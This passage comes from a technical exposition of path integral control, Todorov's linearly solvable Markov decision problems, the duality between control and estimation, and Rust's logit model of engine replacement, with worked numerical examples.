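The problem above never mentioned a divergence or a reference policy, and yet exponential weights came out. The explanation is that the quadratic control cost already is a KL divergence. During a short time dt, the uncontrolled system makes a Gaussian step with mean b dt and variance ν dt. The controlled system makes a Gaussian step with mean (b + u) dt and the same variance. For two Gaussians of equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared difference of the means divided by twice the variance:

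(u dt)² / (2ν dt) = u² dt / (2ν)

Adding up the steps gives the divergence between the controlled and the uncontrolled path distributions,

KL = E[ ∫ u²/(2ν) dt ]

and multiplying by λ = νR turns it into E[∫ ½Ru² dt], which is exactly the control cost. This is a consequence of Girsanov's theorem, which gives the probability ratio for each individual path as well as its average logarithm. Blumenthal and colleagues derive it by relabelling the noise. Any path that the controlled system takes with one sequence of random shocks is also open to the uncontrolled system, if it happens to receive larger or smaller shocks that make up for the missing control.

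The expected total cost is therefore the expected state cost plus λ times the divergence from the passive dynamics. By the tilting result, the best path distribution is the passive one tilted by exp(−state cost/λ).

In this class of problems, a controller can produce this distribution even though tilting changes the probabilities of chance events. The tilt shifts the mean of each random step without changing its variance, and the control can make the same shift. (Changing the variance by a fixed ratio would add the same divergence at every step, however short, so the total would become infinite as the steps shrink.) The controller can therefore deliberately produce any motion that the noise could have produced, with a penalty that matches how unlikely that motion would have been by chance. This is not guaranteed in systems where the control cannot reproduce the effects of the noise.

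The same equality turns Schrödinger's question into a control problem. The most likely way for particles to get from one density to another is also the way that takes the least expected control effort. In the simplest case a particle without drift must arrive at a point y at time T. The uncontrolled particle ends near y with a probability proportional to exp(-(y - x)²/(2ν(T - t))), and u = ν z′/z gives

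u = (y - x)/(T - t)

The best control always steers straight toward the target, at the speed that would reach it exactly on time, regardless of the amount of noise. According to Kappen, noise also makes no difference to the best control whenever the dynamics are linear and all the costs are quadratic.

### Two targets and a delayed decision

With two targets the noise does matter. In Kappen's example the particle has no drift, and at the final time it must be at either +1 or -1. Write h = T - t for the time left. Adding the weights for the two targets gives

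z ∝ exp(-(x - 1)²/(2νh)) + exp(-(x + 1)²/(2νh))

and ν times the slope of log z is

u = (1/h) ( tanh(x/(νh)) - x )

Near the middle, tanh(x/(νh)) is close to x/(νh), so u ≈ (x/h)(1/(νh) - 1). This control pushes the particle back toward zero when h is larger than 1/ν, and away from zero toward the nearer target when h is smaller. The optimal controller therefore keeps the particle near the middle until the time left, h, falls to 1/ν, and only then steers it toward one of the targets.

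For a particle at x = 0.5, halfway between the centre and the target at +1, the numbers are:

| Time left | Best control, ν = 1 | Best control without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | -0.09 | 0.13 |
| 2 | -0.13 | 0.25 |
| 1 | -0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With plenty of time left, noise alone will probably carry the particle close to one of the targets, and effort spent now on reaching +1 would be wasted if the noise carried it toward -1. The control shifts to a target quickly but not instantly, steering toward about ±0.71 at h = 0.8 and about ±0.96 at h = 0.5. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, and the cost-to-go has the same form as the free energy of a magnet that acquires a direction as it cools. Kappen adds that the single switch is special to this example, and that in other problems the best control could in principle alternate between waiting and committing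 several times.

Noise can also change the best route. Kappen imagines a spider that can walk home across a narrow bridge or around a lake. The bridge is shorter, so the spider takes it when there is no noise. In his simulation, the bridge is 0.2 wide and takes 4 units of time to cross. With ν = 0.001, noise displaces the spider by about 0.06 during the crossing, which is safe enough, and the solution follows the shortest path. With ν = 0.1, the typical displacement is 0.63 and the spider would almost certainly drown if it tried to cross, so the best control leads it around the lake, at some distance from the shore.

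In both examples the best policy is deterministic, with a single control for each state and time, so all the randomness in the paths comes from the environment. In the discrete problems of the earlier sections, by contrast, the penalty made the controller itself choose at random.

### Estimating the control by simulation

Under the tilted distribution the average of the first random shock is u dt, because the tilt moves the mean of each step by exactly that amount. Kappen turns this into an algorithm:

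1. From the current state, simulate N paths without control. For each path i, record its first shock dξ_i and its total state cost C_i.
2. Give each path the weight w_i = exp(-C_i/λ).
3. Estimate the control from u dt ≈ Σ w_i dξ_i / Σ w_i.

If the paths that began with a shock to the left turned out well, the controller pushes left. The method needs only a simulator, not derivatives of the cost or the dynamics.

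Most uncontrolled paths are useless for estimating the cost-to-go. In Kappen's test case, a particle must pass through one of two openings in a wall, at positions between -6 and -4 or between 6 and 8, one unit of time after the start. With ν = 1, a particle starting at zero has a probability of about 0.00003 of getting through, so only about three of 100,000 simulated paths do. The weights of those paths differ enormously, because λ is only 0.1 and the final cost is ½x². Kappen reports errors of up to about 6 in the cost-to-go for some starting points, even with 100,000 paths for each.

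Even without walls, a wide spread in path costs can leave few paths that contribute much to the average. If the costs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the effective number of paths among N samples is about N·exp(-s²/λ²). When s is three times the temperature λ, 10,000 paths contribute about as much as one. Costs add up over time and over the parts of a system, so s grows with longer tasks and larger systems. Lowering the temperature reduces the effective number further.

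Importance sampling reduces the problem. One simulates the paths with some guess g for the control and corrects the weights for having done so. By Girsanov's theorem, the cost in the weight becomes

C + ∫ ½R g² dt + ∫ R g dξ

and the new estimate of the control is g plus the weighted average of the first shocks, divided by dt. Any reasonable guess gives the right answer in the limit of many paths, but good guesses get there far sooner. For the wall with two openings, Kappen took the noise-free solutions as guesses, one through each opening. With only 100 paths per starting point, the largest error was about 0.1.

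If the guess g is the optimal control, the corrected cost is the same on every path, and a single simulation gives the exact cost-to-go. This is the continuous version of the previous section's identity, in which cost plus log-ratio was the same along every trajectory. Kappen and Ruiz (2015), in *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference*, prove more generally that controls that make better samplers, as measured by the effective number of paths, also have a lower control cost. One can therefore estimate a control, sample with it, and use the samples to improve it. But sampling becomes efficient only close to the solution, so a hard control problem stays hard unless the first guess is decent.

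### Learning movements on robots

Theodorou, Buchli and Schaal built this loop into a learning algorithm called policy improvement with path integrals, or PI². The robot follows a movement described by a vector of parameters. In each trial, the algorithm adds random noise to the parameters. It then averages the noise across trials, with exponential weights that favour low-cost trials, and adds this average to the parameters. Since the programmer now chooses the noise, they can set the control cost to match it and so satisfy the condition on noise and cost. When the parameters describe a desired movement and an ordinary tracking controller carries it out, the method does not need a model of the robot.

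The algorithm also rescales the costs in every batch of trials, so that the exponent runs from 0 for the best trial to -10 for the worst. The user doesn't have to choose a temperature, but the effective temperature changes from batch to batch, so the algorithm no longer solves one fixed control problem.

They tested PI² on simulated arms that had to pass through a given point at a given moment, and compared it with three methods that follow an estimate of the gradient. The final costs, averaged over ten runs, were:

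| Method | 2 joints | 10 joints | 50 joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI² | 98,000 | 15,700 | 2,800 |
| REINFORCE | 125,000 | 22,000 | 19,500 |
| Policy gradient | 128,000 | 28,000 | 27,000 |
| Natural actor-critic | 113,000 | 48,000 | 22,000 |

PI² also learned about ten times as fast, and its settings stayed the same, while the authors retuned the other methods' learning rates for each task. The 50-joint averages for REINFORCE and the policy gradient method are rough, because their results varied between runs by more than the averages themselves. PoWER, an earlier algorithm that also averages noise with weights based on success but was derived differently, performed almost identically to PI² on the one task that suited both. Most of PI²'s advantage therefore probably comes from the weighted averaging, and the control theory explains why that averaging is sensible.

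In another simulation, a robot dog with 12 joints learned to jump across a gap. It started from a hand-designed jump that barely reached the other side. After about 30 trials (five updates), it landed about 15 cm farther, with nearly its whole body across.

### Replanning fifty times a second

PI² improves one movement over many trials. The other main use of the sampling method is model predictive control, in which the controller replans continuously while the robot moves. At every step it simulates many possible futures from the current state, averages them into a plan, carries out the plan's first control, and uses the rest as its initial guess for the next step. The controller does not have to store a control for every possible state, a requirement that Kappen and Ruiz describe as one of the two main obstacles in the field. They report that a version with importance sampling flew groups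 of 10 to 20 quadrotors in tasks such as several "cats" cooperating to catch a "mouse".

Williams and colleagues developed the best-known version, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015). Earlier methods moved the mean of the sampled controls but kept the natural variance of the system. A well-built machine has very little natural noise, so sampling with that variance is very unlikely to find useful controls. In their simulation of a cart that must swing a pole upright, a controller that explored with only the natural noise never succeeded. Williams and colleagues derived a correction to the weights that lets the designer increase the variance as well. (In continuous time this change would make the divergence infinite, but a computer simulates finite steps, for which the ratio exists.)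 They ran the simulations in parallel on a graphics processor and recomputed the plan every 20 milliseconds.

They compared MPPI with differential dynamic programming, a strong standard method that approximates the cost by a quadratic function around the current plan. On an elliptical track with a target speed of 7 metres per second, the simulated race car under MPPI entered the turns close to that speed and slid through them. Under the standard method, it braked before each turn and had a higher average cost. In a simulated forest with obstacles 3 to 5 metres apart on average, a quadrotor under MPPI flew faster and closer to the obstacles. They attribute this to the cost functions each method can handle. MPPI can assign a large cost to a crash because it only has to evaluate the cost function. A quadratic approximation cannot represent such a jump, so differential dynamic programming needed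 a smooth penalty that kept the quadrotor away from obstacles.

The exponential weights still cause trouble in practice when an algorithm of this family also adapts the variance of its noise. The variance tends to shrink toward zero, which stops exploration before the search has found a good solution. Lefebvre and Crevecoeur (2020), in *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization*, report that several groups had met this problem and doubted that the existing theory would resolve it. Lefebvre and Crevecoeur instead start from a control problem with an explicit entropy term, which removes the need for the condition linking noise and control cost. The resulting method is close to the evolution strategies used for general optimisation, in which a population of random candidates moves toward the more successful ones.

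MPPI is now an ordinary engineering tool. Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation system for mobile robots, includes it among its standard controllers. Researchers in 2026 also use the theory in the opposite direction, applying control to draw samples from difficult distributions. As Blumenthal and colleagues explain, the optimal control is usually intractable in these problems, but it gives an algorithm a definite target to learn, a drift that steers random paths toward regions of high probability. The same idea underlies the steering of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

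## Todorov's linear Bellman equation and the link to estimation, 2006 to 2009

Path integral control needs continuous time, Gaussian noise and a control that enters linearly. Emanuel Todorov asked whether the same substitution could make the Bellman equation linear for other kinds of dynamics. According to *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012), he and Kappen worked independently but built on the same older results, which for decades nobody had used to solve a control problem. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov changed what counts as an action and found a large class of discrete problems for which the substitution makes the Bellman equation linear.

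### Choosing probabilities instead of actions

Ordinarily an action such as "go left" is a label, and what matters about it is the list of probabilities it gives to the possible next states. Todorov dropped the label and let the controller choose the probabilities directly. In state x, the passive dynamics p(x′ | x) describe where the system goes if nobody interferes. The controller replaces them with any distribution u(x′ | x) it likes, except that it cannot reach states that p makes impossible. (Otherwise it could jump straight to the goal.) The step then costs

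q(x) + KL(u(· | x), p(· | x))

where the state cost q can be any function of the state. Todorov describes the second term as a payment. Before each move the controller announces a price log(u(x′ | x)/p(x′ | x)) for every possible next state, and it pays the price of the one that occurs. The price is negative for states that it has made less likely, and the KL divergence is the expected payment. To force an event that would otherwise happen one time in a hundred costs log 100, about 4.6. Forcing a one-in-a-million event costs 13.8.

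The Bellman equation for this problem is

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of { KL(u, p) + E_u[v(x′)] }

The expression in braces is the penalised cost from the tilting result, with v(x′) as the cost of landing in x′ and λ = 1. Its minimum is therefore -log E_p[exp(-v(x′))]. With the desirability z(x) = exp(-v(x)), the equation becomes

z(x) = exp(-q(x)) E_p[z(x′)]

and the best transition probabilities are the passive ones tilted toward desirable states:

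u*(x′ | x) = p(x′ | x) z(x′) / E_p[z(x′)]

The first equation is linear in z and no longer requires a search over actions. In 2009 Todorov wrote that this work had no precursors in discrete domains. Dvijotham and Todorov later acknowledged that the central minimisation had already appeared in research on Bayesian estimation.

The linear Bellman equation is also the backward recursion for combined weights from the deterministic case, with next states replacing actions. Dvijotham and Todorov make this explicit by rewriting the class of problems so that each action leads to one known state and the controller receives an entropy bonus. With Gaussian passive dynamics, the equation becomes the continuous-time equation of path integral control as the time step shrinks to zero.

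### A linear system or an eigenvector

Take a corridor with a goal at one end and two positions, "near" and "far". Left alone, an agent at the near position moves to the goal or to the far position with probability ½ each. From the far position it moves to the near one or stays put, again with probability ½ each. Each step away from the goal costs 1, and the goal itself costs nothing, so its desirability is 1. The other two desirabilities satisfy

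z_near = e^-1 (½ + ½ z_far)

z_far = e^-1 (½ z_near + ½ z_far)

which gives z_near = 0.192 and z_far = 0.043, or costs-to-go of 1.65 and 3.14. The best controller moves from near to the goal with probability 0.96 and from far to near with probability 0.82.

For any number of states the calculation has the same form. Let N stand for the ordinary states and T for the terminal ones, and let P_NN and P_NT hold the passive probabilities of moving from N to N and from N to T. Then

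(diag(exp(q_N)) - P_NN) z_N = P_NT exp(-q_T)

Solving one linear system gives the whole solution. The standard method of policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and it solves a system of this size in every round.

Another method, which Todorov calls Z iteration, starts with z = 1 everywhere and applies the equation repeatedly. In the corridor, each pass eventually cuts the error to about 30% of what it was. In general, this factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that links the ordinary states to each other. Higher state costs reduce the factor, which speeds up convergence. In Todorov's trials on randomly generated problems, the number of passes did not grow systematically with the number of states.

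For a task that never ends, the aim may be the lowest average cost per step, c. In that case Todorov obtains

exp(-c) z(x) = exp(-q(x)) E_p[z(x′)]

so z is an eigenvector, and the largest eigenvalue is exp(-c). (For the coin with a price on heads, tossed forever, this eigenvalue is 0.68 and the average cost is 0.38 per toss, as it was for a single toss.) Discounting is the exception among the usual formulations. A discount factor γ puts z to the power γ inside the expectation, and the equation is no longer linear, although Todorov found that the corresponding iteration still converged quickly.

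### Shortest paths across the internet

In the 2009 paper, Todorov first applied the method to finding the length of the shortest path through a network. This problem is outside the class because it has no passive dynamics or KL penalty. To make it fit, one can let the passive dynamics be a random walk on the network and add a penalty of ρ for every step before the destination. The KL penalty at each step is bounded, so for large ρ the step penalties dominate and v(x)/ρ approaches the number of steps in the shortest path from x.

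In the corridor, ρ = 1 is too small. The estimates are then the costs-to-go above, 1.65 and 3.14, but the correct lengths are 1 and 2. With ρ = 10 the estimates are 1.07 and 2.14, close enough that rounding down gives the correct lengths.

Todorov used a 2003 map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links. With ρ = 40, rounding down recovered the exact distance from every node to a chosen destination, up to the maximum of 15 steps. The computation was about 5 times faster than dynamic programming adapted to the same problem. He then solved 500 versions with randomly chosen destinations for each of ten values of ρ between 25 and 70. Some rounded lengths were wrong when ρ was too low, and some desirabilities became numerically zero when it was too high. The zeros would be expected, since a node 15 steps away has a desirability below exp(-750) at ρ = 50. A comfortable range of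 values in between produced neither kind of error.

The factor of 5 is weak evidence about the best way to find shortest paths. Todorov suspected that specialised algorithms would be less efficient than linear solvers, but he had not compared them. When all links have the same length, breadth-first search can find the exact distances by spreading outward from the destination one link at a time. It examines each link only twice, while an iterative linear solver uses every link on every pass.

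### Fitting an ordinary problem into the class

A second experiment dealt with ordinary actions, each of which has fixed transition probabilities and a fixed cost. The idea is to invent passive dynamics and a state cost under which every ordinary action has exactly its original price. For each state x and action a, one requires

q(x) + KL(p(· | x, a), p(· | x)) = c(x, a)

and solves for q and p. These equations are linear in q and log p, apart from the condition that the probabilities sum to one, which a choice of q can satisfy.

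Suppose there are two possible next states. One action leads to them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at a cost of 1, and the other with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 at a cost of 2. The solution is q = 0.99 with passive probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16. The first action's probabilities are close to the passive ones, while the second action has a KL penalty of 1.01. These passive dynamics are a mathematical device and need not describe how the real system behaves without control.

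The new problem is easier to solve but not equivalent to the original, because its controller can also choose distributions that no ordinary action produces. After solving it, Todorov replaced each optimal distribution with the nearest one that an ordinary action could produce.

His test case was a machine whose condition ranges from 1 to 100, where higher numbers mean more wear. The machine runs for 50 time steps, and each step costs 0.02 times its current condition. Without repairs, it stays the same or deteriorates by up to 8 points with probability 0.9, and otherwise improves by up to 9 points. The owner can spend between 0 and 0.9 per step on repairs, in units of 0.1, and each unit shifts the distribution of the next condition down by one point. Over 5,000 combinations of time and condition, the approximate and exact costs-to-go had an R² of 0.993. The resulting policy cost 0.9% more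 than the optimal one, whereas a random policy cost 64% more.

In an earlier test Todorov had used a grid with obstacles, where each action reached the intended neighbouring square with probability 0.8 and had a random cost between 1 and 10. The R² was 0.986, and the approximate costs-to-go were too low, as expected when the controller has extra options. He had no bounds on the error in either case. Both results are good, but the problems are small and chance affects every action in them in much the same way, so the results do not guarantee a good approximation on other problems.

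### The car on a hill

The next problem was continuous and did belong to the class. A car on a curved road, subject to gravity and random disturbances, must park at a given place on the slope at low speed, and the cost combines time with control energy. Todorov divided position and speed into a grid of 101 by 101 states. He solved the discretised problem in three ways: by Z iteration on the linear equation, and by policy iteration and value iteration on a conventional version with 101 possible accelerations. (Value iteration applies the ordinary Bellman equation over and over.)

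All three methods produced equally good controllers. Counting each matrix-vector multiplication as one update, Z iteration needed about a tenth as many updates as policy iteration and a hundredth as many as value iteration. This count understates Z iteration's advantage because it leaves out the search for the best of the 101 accelerations, which only the conventional methods need. Policy iteration with an exact linear solver took 10 rounds, while the linear equation needs only one comparable solve. The speed-up is therefore what the theory predicts for a problem whose noise and control cost already fit the class.

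The same structure helps with the reverse problem of inferring costs from behaviour. Earlier methods required guessing a cost function, solving the control problem, comparing the result with the data and trying again. In Todorov's class, the negative log-likelihood of the observed moves under the optimal probabilities is a convex function of v, so one can minimise it directly and then compute q from the linear equation. Todorov did this for the car with 20 observed moves from each state and recovered the cost-to-go for the states that at least one of those moves had reached.

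### Z-learning

If the passive dynamics and state costs are unknown, an agent can still learn z by watching the system. After seeing a move from x to x′ and the state cost q, it updates its estimate by

z(x) ← (1 - η) z(x) + η exp(-q) z(x′)

where η is a learning rate that decreases over time. This is Z-learning. It estimates the optimal cost-to-go even though the agent watches only the uncontrolled system. Q-learning, the standard method with this ability, stores a value for every pair of state and action, and each of its updates includes a minimum over actions.

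To compare the two methods fairly, Todorov needed two problems with the same solution. He took a grid with obstacles and a goal, and computed the optimal transition probabilities. The passive dynamics were a random walk over at most 9 next states. For Q-learning, he built an ordinary problem in which one action in each state had these optimal probabilities. The other actions assigned the same probabilities to different neighbours, and all actions in a state had the same cost. He tuned the learning rates separately and repeated every run 10 times.

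Z-learning approached the correct costs-to-go faster and produced better policies while learning. Both methods did better when the agent followed its current best policy instead of walking at random. In the 2006 version of the test, the two methods learned equally fast on a small grid, and Z-learning was faster only on a larger one.

Much of the difference arises because Z-learning learns one quantity per state, while Q-learning learns up to nine. Z-learning also has less to learn because its update already includes the form of the control cost. It is model-free only when it learns from passive behaviour. If the agent follows some other policy û, it must multiply the last term of the update by p(x′ | x)/û(x′ | x), which requires knowing p. Computing a policy from z also requires p, since u* is proportional to p times z.

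### Adding solutions together

A linear equation has another useful property, which Todorov developed in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009). Take several problems with the same passive dynamics, state costs and terminal states, but different final costs f_1, f_2 and so on. Let z_k be the desirability function of problem k. If a new problem has the final cost

f(x) = -log Σ_k w_k exp(-f_k(x))

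for some positive weights w_k, its desirability at the terminal states is Σ_k w_k z_k. Because the equation is linear, the same sum is then correct at every other state. The best controller for the new problem is a mixture of the old ones,

u*(x′ | x) = Σ_k m_k(x) u_k*(x′ | x), with m_k(x) = w_k z_k(x) / Σ_j w_j z_j(x)

so each old controller has more influence where its own task is going well.

Suppose a corridor has three positions and an exit at each end, the passive dynamics are a random walk, and each step has a cost of 1. If only the left exit is allowed, the desirabilities from left to right are 0.191, 0.036 and 0.007. If only the right exit is allowed, these values are reversed. Adding the two solutions at each position gives 0.197, 0.073 and 0.197, the exact solution when both exits are allowed. The optimal controller is a mixture of the two single-exit controllers. At the leftmost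 position, the left-exit controller has a weight of 0.97, and the agent leaves by that exit on its next step with probability 0.93. At the middle position, allowing the second exit lowers the cost-to-go by log 2, from 3.32 to 2.62.

The new final cost f is a soft minimum of the old ones, so addition solves tasks of the form "reach this target or that one". It does not combine tasks that must both succeed, and it does not cover changes in the state costs.

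One application starts from problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, known as LQG problems, which have efficient exact solutions. Adding their desirabilities solves problems whose final cost is the negative logarithm of any mixture of Gaussians, which can approximate almost any shape. For example, with seven evenly spaced targets on a line, the final cost f is a soft minimum of seven parabolas and has an almost flat bottom. The resulting controller pushes the state back when it leaves the flat region and saves energy by doing nothing while the state is inside.

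Todorov also asked how few component solutions one needs. On a disk-shaped area with 24,520 interior and 4,163 boundary states, he approximated a family of tasks that differed in where the agent should leave the disk. Both 70 and 40 components reproduced z well, but the approximate z became negative in places near the boundary, which left the cost-to-go, -log z, undefined there.

The largest of these computations modelled a two-jointed human arm with about 20 million discrete states. Noise can carry the arm to only about 50 states in one step of 0.02 seconds, so the iteration converged in about 30 passes and less than two minutes. A controller that mixed the solutions for two targets reached for one or the other depending on where the hand started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand. Todorov called the model preliminary. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid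 fields, and cognitive control* (2021) uses the linear equation to model planning in the brain, with habits as a graded pull toward default behaviour.

### What Kalman noticed

Control theory has a sister problem, estimation, which is to work out the hidden state of a system from noisy measurements. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the Kalman filter does this by tracking a mean and a variance Σ. In one dimension, let the state drift at the rate Ax with noise of variance C² per unit of time, and let a sensor measure Hx with noise of variance D². Then

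dΣ/dt = C² + 2AΣ - (H²/D²)Σ²

Noise in the dynamics adds uncertainty and measurements remove it. Now take the control problem with the same drift, a control that enters as Bu, and cost ½Qx² + ½Ru². Its cost-to-go is ½Vx² plus a constant, and V satisfies

-dV/dt = Q + 2AV - (B²/R)V²

The error covariance in the Kalman filter and the cost-to-go matrix in linear-quadratic control follow the same equation, the Riccati equation, except that it runs forward in time for the filter and backward for control. Rudolf Kalman pointed this out in the 1960 paper that introduced the filter, and engineers have since used this correspondence to apply results from one problem to the other.

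In *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008), Todorov argued that this match is an accident of the linear case. In more than one dimension it pairs the matrix A with its transpose, and it is unclear what the transpose of a nonlinear function would be. He thought a second problem was more fundamental. If costs correspond to negative log-probabilities, a steeply curved cost-to-go should correspond to a small variance, but Kalman's match pairs a large V with a large Σ.

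Todorov therefore rewrote the filter in terms of the inverse variance S = 1/Σ, which gives

dS/dt = H²/D² - 2AS - C²S²

and compared this with the equation for V. All the counterparts change:

| Control problem | Counterpart in Kalman's match | Counterpart in Todorov's match |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the cost-to-go, V | Variance, Σ | Inverse variance, 1/Σ |
| Drift, A | A transposed | -A |
| State cost, Q | Noise in the dynamics, C² | Precision of the measurements, H²/D² |
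| Effect of control relative to its cost, B²/R | Precision of the measurements, H²/D² | Noise in the dynamics, C² |

The minus sign in front of A amounts to reversing time, which cancels the other reversal, so both problems can have the same dynamics, linear or not. The last row, B²/R = C², is the condition in path integral control that makes the control equation linear.

### Costs as evidence

The discrete version of Todorov's duality is the easiest to state. Suppose a system moves according to the passive dynamics p, unseen, and produces a measurement y_t at every step. Let r(x, t) be the probability of all the measurements from time t onward, given that the state at time t is x. It satisfies

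r(x, t) = p(y_t | x) Σ_x′ p(x′ | x) r(x′, t + 1)

The first factor is the probability of the current measurement, and the sum covers everything after it. The desirability satisfies

z(x, t) = exp(-q(x)) Σ_x′ p(x′ | x) z(x′, t + 1)

Suppose a sensor reads 0 with probability exp(-q(x)) and 1 otherwise. The state cost q(x) must be nonnegative, or this probability would exceed one. If every reading is 0, the two equations are identical. Todorov's theorem is that exp(-v(x, t)) is then proportional to r(x, t), the probability of the future measurements given the present state.

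In the two-position corridor, z_near = 0.192 is the probability that an uncontrolled walker at the near position reaches the goal with a reading of 0 at every step on the way. The direct path contributes ½·e^-1 = 0.184, and detours contribute the rest. In this class of problems, the optimal transition probabilities are those of the uncontrolled walker given that all the readings are 0.

Multiplying the optimal transition probabilities along a path gives the posterior probability of the whole path. The most probable path minimises the sum of q(x) - log p(x′ | x), so finding it is a control problem without randomness. Todorov used this to compute the most likely route of the optimally controlled car. The duality also allows estimation algorithms to be used for control. Todorov noted one obstacle in 2008, which is that particle filters, which represent a distribution by samples, usually run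 forward in time, while control requires one that runs backward.

Fleming and Mitter had earlier come close to Todorov's link between control and estimation. According to Kim and Mehta's *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control* (2024), their influential 1982 paper, *Optimal control and nonlinear filtering for nondegenerate diffusion processes*, used the logarithmic transformation to turn the nonlinear filtering equation into the equation of a control problem. The negative logarithm of the filter's density is therefore a cost-to-go, but Fleming and Mitter did not make clear which control problem it belongs to. Todorov adds that their version is less natural than his because they worked with the forward filter.

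In 2003 Mitter and Newton, in *A Variational Approach to Nonlinear Estimation*, supplied the control problem. They start from Bayes' rule and show that the posterior is the distribution that minimises

KL(q, prior) + E_q[-log likelihood]

which is the tilting result with λ = 1. Suppose a machine has a fault with probability 0.01, and an alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and 0.05 otherwise. After an alarm the posterior probability of a fault is 0.15, and the sum is 2.84, the negative log-probability of the alarm itself. Ignoring the alarm gives 2.97, and declaring a fault with certainty gives 4.71. Mitter and Newton interpret the excess over 2.84 as information that the observation did not contain. For a hidden state that diffuses continuously, changing its distribution means adding a control to its drift, so finding the posterior becomes a control problem with a quadratic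 control cost.

Todorov's verdict on Kalman's duality has only partly held up, and Kim and Mehta argue that nonlinearity was not the real obstacle to extending it. In Kalman's version, the controls are the weights that an estimator gives to the measurements, and the cost is the estimator's mean squared error. The dual system runs backward from the final time, but for a nonlinear system the best weights depend on earlier measurements, which accumulate forward. *Duality for Nonlinear Filtering II* (Kim and Mehta, 2022) resolves this conflict with a type of stochastic equation that runs backward but uses only the measurements available so far, and it recovers Kalman's duality as the linear case. There are therefore two dualities with nonlinear versions, but only the one that Mitter, Newton and Todorov developed equates exponentiated costs with probabilities.

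### The limits of the class

Todorov's linear equation requires a KL control cost, which he considered a mild restriction because it reduces to the familiar quadratic cost in continuous problems. He saw a greater limitation in the requirement that noise and control be able to cause the same transitions. Dvijotham and Todorov described this as interchangeability, meaning that whatever the controller can achieve could also happen by chance, and vice versa. This excludes systems with disturbances that the controls cannot counteract directly, such as a car that can only steer and brake but may also get a flat tyre.

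The noise level and the control cost are also coupled, as in path integral control, so the control cost is high in a system with little noise. Raising the state costs can compensate, but only until exp(-q) becomes too small for the computer to represent.

Dvijotham and Todorov later widened the class of problems to include a second player who also shifts the probabilities. A slightly different exponential transformation still makes the equation linear. They tested the method on a car that had to stay as high as possible on a landscape with a tall, steep hill and a lower, gentler one. The car spent more time on the gentle hill with an adversary, more on the steep hill with a helper, and about equal time on each with neither. The same equations describe a controller that minimises the expected exponential of its cost, so the second player's strength corresponds to the controller's attitude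 to risk.

The duality covers general nonlinear estimation problems but only the linearly solvable class of control problems. Todorov conjectured that control problems outside this class may have no estimation counterpart. Most everyday decisions under uncertainty lie outside it. A gambler, for example, can choose a bet but not bias the dice, whereas a controller in Todorov's class can change the probabilities of outcomes directly, subject to a penalty.

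## Random dynamics: from Rust's choice model to maximum causal entropy, 1987 to 2010

Todorov's controller can change the transition probabilities, subject to a penalty. Economists who study behaviour usually assume instead that people choose among fixed options whose outcomes are left to chance. Trying to explain observed choices led them to a soft recursion nearly twenty years before Todorov's linear equation.

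### A bus manager's private reasons

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, asked whether Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, followed an optimal rule when he decided to replace engines. As Iskhakov's course notes describe the problem, each bus came in for repair once a month, and Zurcher chose between ordinary maintenance and an overhauled or new engine. Replacing an engine is expensive up front, but an old engine costs more to keep running. Zurcher supplied the data, which were monthly odometer readings for 162 buses, according to R-bloggers' *Dynamic discrete choice models, reinforcement learning and Harold, part 1*.

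An ordinary optimal policy cannot explain such data because it picks one best action in each state. If Zurcher replaced one engine and kept another with the same mileage, the model gives at least one of those decisions a probability of zero. Rust assumed that Zurcher knew things the odometer does not record, such as an odd noise or whether a mechanic was free. Zurcher takes the option a with the smallest Q(s, a) - ε_a, where Q(s, a) is a cost the researcher can model and ε_a is a shock that only Zurcher sees. His choice therefore looks random to the researcher, even though it is deterministic once the shocks are known. Daniel McFadden had built a model of this kind for single choices in 1973, and Rust extended it to sequences of choices.

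### How extreme-value shocks soften the minimum

Suppose the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, also known as the type 1 extreme value distribution, with scale λ and mean zero:

G(x) = P(ε ≤ x) = exp(-exp(-x/λ - 0.577))

The constant 0.577 (Euler's constant) makes the mean zero. Let w_a = exp(-Q(s, a)/λ). The net benefit of option a is ε_a - Q(s, a), and the probability that it is at most x is

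G(x + Q(s, a)) = G(x)^(w_a)

If w_a were a whole number, this would be the distribution of the best of w_a independent draws from G. Choosing among the options is therefore like a lottery in which option a has w_a tickets out of a total of W = Σ_a w_a. The probability that the winning ticket belongs to option a is w_a/W, so

π(a | s) = exp(-Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(-Q(s, b)/λ)

Economists call this the logit formula. The integral that proves it gives the same answer when w_a is not a whole number. The best net benefit has the distribution G(x)^W, which equals G(x - λ log W). This is the original distribution moved up by λ log W, so the expected cost of the option that Zurcher takes is

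V(s) = -λ log Σ_a exp(-Q(s, a)/λ)

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives short proofs of both formulas in terms of rewards.

These are the soft value and policy with an entropy bonus, and here the bonus is what the manager gains by seeing the shocks before he chooses. With λ = 1 and two options that each cost 1, his average cost is only 1 - log 2 = 0.31, because he can take whichever option has the better shock that month. When he takes option a, its shock averages -λ log π(a | s). With λ = 1, that is 4.6 for an option he takes one time in a hundred. In this model, the entropy bonus favours states with more actions because each extra option is another chance of a good shock.

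Mileage rises by a random amount each month, and Zurcher cannot influence it. Like any other cost minimiser, he averages over what may happen next:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

This is the fixed-dynamics recursion with a discount factor γ added. It requires this month's shocks to be independent of next month's, given the mileage. That is a strong assumption about engines, since a bearing that is noisy in March will probably still be noisy in April. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call both this assumption and the Gumbel distribution restrictive, and explain that these assumptions keep the computation manageable. Normally distributed shocks, for example, give no closed-form formula.

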